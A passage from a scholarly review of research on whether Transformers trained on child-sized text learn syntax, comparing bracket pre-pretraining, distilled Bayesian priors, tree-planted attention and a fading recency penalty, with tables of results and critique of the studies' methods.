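Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, compared the results of nine studies, including the BabyLM winners and the models described above. They found no consistent benefit from child-directed speech, or from transcribed speech in general. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human-level accuracy, which they put at about 90%. In their view, experiments with language models have not settled whether a learner can acquire syntax without biases specific to language.

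The review misreports Padovani and colleagues' Zorro scores as 61% for both corpora instead of 76% and 69%, and in one passage it wrongly states that Yedetore and colleagues' models preferred the hierarchical rule. Correcting these mistakes doesn't weaken the main conclusions. CHILDES has an advantage on Zorro and a disadvantage on agreement, which fits the description "mixed effects".

Bazin and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if language models learned as children do, more realistic training text should change their performance, so the lack of a clear effect suggests that the two learn differently. But children may not need child-directed speech either. The review cites research on Tsimane children, who hear very little of it. If children can learn grammar from many kinds of speech, a model that does equally well with different corpora resembles them in that respect.

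Yang and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion. They think the models' above-chance scores without direct evidence in training challenge the claim that innate syntax is the only route to these generalisations. They agree that children learn more efficiently. In the studies they cite, accuracy on question formation was 38% in the younger group of children (up to four years and seven months) and 80% in the older group (up to nearly six). The Transformers' scores stayed near 50% however much child-like text they got. The children's task was harder, because they had to produce the questions.

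For question formation, Bazin and colleagues' caution is better supported, because the 5-gram models beat the Transformers at every size when the direct evidence was removed. But their 90% threshold is too strict as a general test, because a model that reliably learned part of a rule from indirect evidence would weaken the argument for innate syntax even if it never matched an adult. Islands are the closest case, but the models needed 100 million words to make their clearest gains there, more than Yang and colleagues think a child hears by age five.

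## Giving a model a bias towards structure

Transformers trained on about as many words as a child encounters learn some grammar but don't reliably settle on structural rules. They may need a bias towards structure, which researchers have tried to provide by training them on an artificial language before English, showing them syntax trees during training, and restricting their memory early in training.

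### Brackets before English

Pre-pretraining is a short phase of training on an artificial language before the model sees any natural language. The artificial language usually consists of brackets, because a closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one, much as a verb has to match its subject. In a Dyck language, every bracket has a partner and the pairs nest inside each other, as in `([{}])`. In Shuffled Dyck, each kind of bracket still has to balance, but the pairs can cross, as in `([{])}`. Crossing links are rare in natural languages, though Swiss German has a well-known example.

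In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained Transformers on artificial data with nested links, crossing links, or a vocabulary in which a few words are very common and most are rare. They then measured how well the models learned a range of natural languages. Crossing links helped most, which is surprising because most English syntax is nested.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, offer an explanation. They think a good practice language needs links like those in natural language, but must also be one that a Transformer can learn well enough to handle longer strings. Shuffled Dyck is easy in this sense because counting is sufficient. For each kind of bracket b, the string must satisfy

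open<sub>b</sub>(i) ≥ close<sub>b</sub>(i) at every position i, with equality at the end,

where open<sub>b</sub>(i) and close<sub>b</sub>(i) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets of that kind so far. Nested brackets require more memory. After ten opening brackets of two kinds, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences, and each needs a different ending. With shuffled brackets only the totals matter, and there are just 11 possibilities.

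Hu and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 160 million parameters. After the first phase, each model trained on about 665 million tokens of English web text. The table shows results for the best length of bracket training they tried. The error is the average negative log-probability of the next token, so lower is better.

| First phase | Error on English | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% |
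| Other English text | 3.754 | 71.0% |
| Nested brackets, one kind | 3.760 | 71.7% |
| Nested brackets, 64 kinds | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| Shuffled brackets, 64 kinds | 3.741 | 71.8% |
| Strings repeated twice, such as 123123 | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Random zeros and ones | 3.810 | 71.2% |

The grammar gains were very small. Shuffled brackets raised the BLiMP score by 0.8 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.1 among scores without pre-pretraining. Even random strings raised it by 0.2. The largest gains from shuffled brackets were on words like "ever", which need a suitable context ("Only Bill would ever complain"), and on irregular word forms, which have nothing to do with nesting. Scores fell slightly on binding and on sentences with fillers and gaps.

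Training a Pythia model with a billion parameters on shuffled brackets before English reduced the training data it needed by 33%. With about 30 million tokens of brackets first, the model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the same error as a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English alone.

It isn't clear how much of this saving comes from structure. In the smaller model, a first phase of ordinary English reduced error about two thirds as much as shuffled Dyck did. Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually at the start of both phases, so restarting the learning rate schedule may itself have helped. That can't be the whole explanation, because a first phase of random strings made the error worse. Imitations that matched only the single tokens, pairs or triples of shuffled Dyck also worked less well than shuffled Dyck itself, so its longer links contribute something.

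Some evidence suggests that the model reuses what it learns from brackets. Hu and colleagues found the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, then trained the whole model on English. When they kept only those heads, the model did better on English and on BLiMP than when they kept the other half or a random half. The heads may not do the same job in English as they did for brackets.

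But I would hesitate to call this a bias towards trees. A model can follow the rule of shuffled Dyck with 64 counters and no tree, although Hu and colleagues describe the language as hierarchical. Training on it may mainly teach a model to keep track of distant items, which helps with grammar but doesn't favour a rule about "the main auxiliary" over one about "the first auxiliary". Nested brackets are closer to a sentence's tree, and they did just as well on both measures but needed twice as much bracket training.

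### Practising on thousands of small languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) use thousands of artificial languages, chosen to reflect the preferences of a Bayesian learner, whereas pre-pretraining uses one. Their network is an LSTM, not a Transformer, but the method is relevant because it is designed to transfer a precisely defined bias.

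The Bayesian learner builds definitions of languages from a set of basic operations and gives shorter definitions a higher prior probability. In each of 25,000 rounds, the program draws a language from this prior and trains a copy of the LSTM on strings from it. It then tests the copy on new strings and adjusts the original:

θ ← θ − β ∇<sub>θ</sub> L<sub>test</sub>(θ′),

where θ holds the original's parameters, θ′ is what they become after the copy's training, L<sub>test</sub> is the copy's error on the new strings, and β sets the size of the adjustment. The original never has to master any one language. It moves towards starting parameters from which a copy can learn the next language quickly.

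McCoy and Griffiths report that the resulting network learned formal patterns from a few examples, as a Bayesian learner would. It also learned from a corpus of natural English, and then handled recursion and priming (the effect of earlier sentences on later ones) better than a standard network did.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method doesn't transfer a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas this network starts from good initial weights and then trains in the ordinary way. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each test language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for 55, the network overfitted and its error on new strings rose.

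They also tested the network on a language in which each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. The Bayesian learner finds the exact rule. After training on ten strings with at most four a's, the network predicted the end of the string correctly for up to 51 a's. After training on 100,000 strings with up to 37 a's, it was correct only up to 45. McCoy and Griffiths' own score didn't reveal this limit because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings.

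The objection to the word "prior" matters less here, because a starting point that makes a learner settle on one rule is an inductive bias in the usual sense. Going from four a's to 51 is also considerable generalisation. But more data didn't lead the network to the general rule, so it seems to have acquired a useful approximation to counting rather than the Bayesian learner's preference for the exact solution.

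### Planting trees in attention

A more direct approach is to tell the model which words belong together. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, do this through attention. An automatic parser first draws a tree for every training sentence, with links between related words. The distance D<sub>ij</sub> between two words is the number of links on the path between them. When the model has to predict word i + 1, the target for its attention to an earlier word j is

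S<sub>ij</sub> = exp(−D<sub>i+1,j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k≤i</sub> exp(−D<sub>i+1,k</sub>).

Each additional link therefore divides the target by about 2.7. Suppose the model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and the next word is "are". The table gives the targets from this formula, and the targets if distance were counted in words instead.

| Earlier word | Links to "are" | Target from the tree | Target from word order |
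|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 19% | 1% |
| keys | 1 | 52% | 3% |
| to | 2 | 19% | 9% |
| the | 4 | 3% | 23% |
| cabinet | 3 | 7% | 64% |

The tree directs attention to "keys", and word order directs it to the attractor "cabinet". During training, a penalty measures how far the model's real attention weights W<sub>ij</sub> are from the targets:

L = L<sub>next</sub> + λ · average over i of Σ<sub>j</sub> S<sub>ij</sub> log(S<sub>ij</sub> / W<sub>ij</sub>).

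L<sub>next</sub> is the usual error in predicting words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yoshida and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and applied the penalty to only one attention head, in the last layer.

A tree-planted model the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on about 1.8 million sentences, did better than an ordinary Transformer on SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests that includes agreement and centre-embedding. It also beat several models that generate a tree along with each sentence. Those models take a lot of computation to run, because finding the probability of a sentence means adding up its probability over hundreds of possible trees. The tree-planted model avoids this computation because it needs no trees after training.

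Yoshida and colleagues compare their method with earlier penalties from Strubell and colleagues (2018) and Chen and colleagues (2023), which train the model to attend from each word to its parent or children in the tree. This suits a model that processes the whole sentence at once, but not one that predicts the next word. For example, the parent of "keys" is "are", which hasn't appeared yet when the model processes "keys". Tree-planting avoids this problem by measuring distances from the word the model is about to predict.

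The parser gives the model a great deal of help that a child doesn't have. It processes the complete sentence before drawing the tree, and it was trained on sentences that people had labelled by hand. Even nativists don't think anyone gives children the correct analysis of each English sentence. Success with tree-planting would show that a Transformer can use structural information well, but not how a child might get that information.

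### A memory that grows

Limiting a model's memory requires no such help. Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children may learn language well partly because they can't remember much, which makes them concentrate on small pieces first. Mita and colleagues turned this "less is more" idea into a change to attention in 2025. Yang and colleagues give the formula for the attention weights at position i as

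softmax(q<sub>i</sub>K<sup>⊤</sup> + r<sup>t</sup> · b<sub>i</sub>), where b<sub>i</sub> = [−(i − 1), …, −1, 0].

The first term holds the ordinary attention scores, and b<sub>i</sub> subtracts more from a word's score the further back the word is. The number r is between 0 and 1, so r<sup>t</sup> shrinks with each pass t through the data. With r = 0.6, a word ten places back loses 6 points when t = 1, which divides its weight by about 400 relative to the current word. By t = 10 it loses only 0.06 points, which barely changes its weight.

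Early in training, this is a bias towards nearness, the cue behind many of the surface heuristics in earlier sections. The model is meant to learn small phrases first and combine them when its memory improves. But it could also learn to match verbs with the nearest noun and keep doing so even when its memory improves. Qin and colleagues' models needed centre-embedded sentences to learn the hierarchical rule for questions, and a short memory makes those sentences harder to learn from.

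### Testing the biases on a child's amount of text

Yang and colleagues compared bracket training, tree-planting and the fading recency penalty in their third PoSH-Bench experiment. They trained small four-layer Transformers for ten passes through the 10-million-word corpus that contains no direct evidence about questions or binding, using three random seeds per condition. Bracket training lasted 2,000 steps and used shuffled Dyck. They also tested bracket training and the recency penalty together.

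On the broad grammar tests (BLiMP, Zorro and SCaMP), tree-planted models did best, followed by models with the recency penalty. On PoSH-Bench the differences were much smaller and less consistent. Yang and colleagues plot these results but don't give exact scores. For scale, the next table includes the accuracy of their plain Transformer in the first experiment, which used the same corpus but a different training schedule. It also shows children's accuracy in earlier studies, with the younger group first.

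| Phenomenon | Plain Transformer | Children | Bias that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7% | 38% → 80% | Tree-planting |
| Binding | 52.8% | 57.5% → 89.4% | Tree-planting |
| Islands | 68.2% | 55.3% → 92.5% (complex noun phrases) | Brackets with recency penalty |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | – | None singled out |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the biases improve general competence but don't carry over to the constructions in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. This seems too strong for tree-planting, which helped with two of the four constructions. The gain on binding also appeared on the other test sets, and it makes sense because the formula gives more attention to words that are closer in the tree. In "the man who helped the girl likes himself", "himself" is two links from "man" and four from "girl", although "girl" is nearer in the sentence. The formula therefore gives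 "man" about seven times as much attention as "girl".

The result for questions is harder to interpret because the parser's training examples may have included some questions that distinguish between the two rules. Its trees could therefore bring back part of the evidence that Yang and colleagues had filtered out.

### Results that change between versions

The findings have also changed as the research developed. The unpublished draft *Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?* (Yang, 2025) tested brackets and the recency penalty but not tree-planting. After that draft, an earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper tested all three.

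| Phenomenon | 2025 draft | Earlier version of the paper | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Brackets lowered scores | Brackets helped | Tree-planting helped |
| Binding | Brackets lowered scores | Tree-planting helped | Tree-planting helped |
| Islands | Brackets lowered scores | No gain from brackets or recency | Brackets with recency helped |
| Overall on PoSH-Bench | Recency lowered scores | Tree-planting did worst | Tree-planting slightly ahead |

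The benefit of tree-planting for binding is the only one that appears in both versions that tested it. Some of the other results may have changed because the test items did. For example, the draft used different pairs for complex noun phrases. Each version supports a different conclusion about which bias helps with questions.

The broad grammar gains are more stable. In Yang's draft, bracket training and the recency penalty both raised average scores on the general tests, a useful check of the original methods on a different corpus. Yang also tested whether very long training would help, as it had in Murty and colleagues' experiments with artificial questions. A six-layer model did worse on most of the constructions after 300,000 steps than after 50,000. Its score on islands with complex noun phrases rose by about 20 points between 50,000 and 80,000 steps, but this was a single run. These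 results are modest evidence that Yedetore and colleagues' models, trained on a similarly small corpus, did not fail simply because training ended too soon.

### Wrong bias, wrong strength or poor measurement?

One possible explanation is that some of these biases don't match the constructions. Islands limit which links are possible, but in shuffled Dyck any link can cross any other, so bracket training gives a model no practice with such limits. The recency penalty also has no obvious connection to the rule for moving auxiliaries. Yang and colleagues suggest that children may need several biases working together. The island result for brackets with recency offers slight support for this, but it covers only one combination and one kind of construction.

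The strength of each bias may also have been wrong. Hu and colleagues found that too much bracket training hurts a model's English, and that the best amount was about 5% of the English training that followed. If Yang and colleagues used the batch size and text length from their first experiment, their 2,000 steps of brackets would come to about 33 million tokens. That would be more than twice the size of the English corpus and over a fifth of the tokens in ten passes through it, so the bias may have been too strong. Yoshida and colleagues found that tree-planting worked badly when λ was too high or too low. Yang and colleagues used one setting for each method because a full search would have taken too much computing.

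Poor measurement is at least as likely an explanation. In the first experiment, the plain Transformer's score on islands with complex noun phrases had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three seeds, so a bias would need a very large effect to stand out. The average for this condition was also 51.2% in the earlier version of the paper but is 37.4% in the current one. A gain on binding as a whole is ambiguous too, because a model can get some of the items right by choosing the nearest noun. Whether tree-planting helps on the other items matters more.

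The training settings are another source of doubt. The main text describes the same settings for all the biases, apart from the changes needed to train on single sentences. But the appendix gives the recency models a batch size of 512 and a maximum text length of 32 tokens, while the first experiment used a batch size of 32 and a maximum length of 512 tokens. If only the recency models had these settings, part of their advantage on the broad tests could come from the settings rather than the fading penalty.

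A better comparison would use many more seeds, tune each bias separately, and report results on the hard binding items separately. It would also include tree-planted models whose trees come from random links or plain word order, both of which Yoshida and colleagues used as controls. Without these controls, it is difficult to tell whether correct trees help with questions or any extra guidance for attention would work as well.
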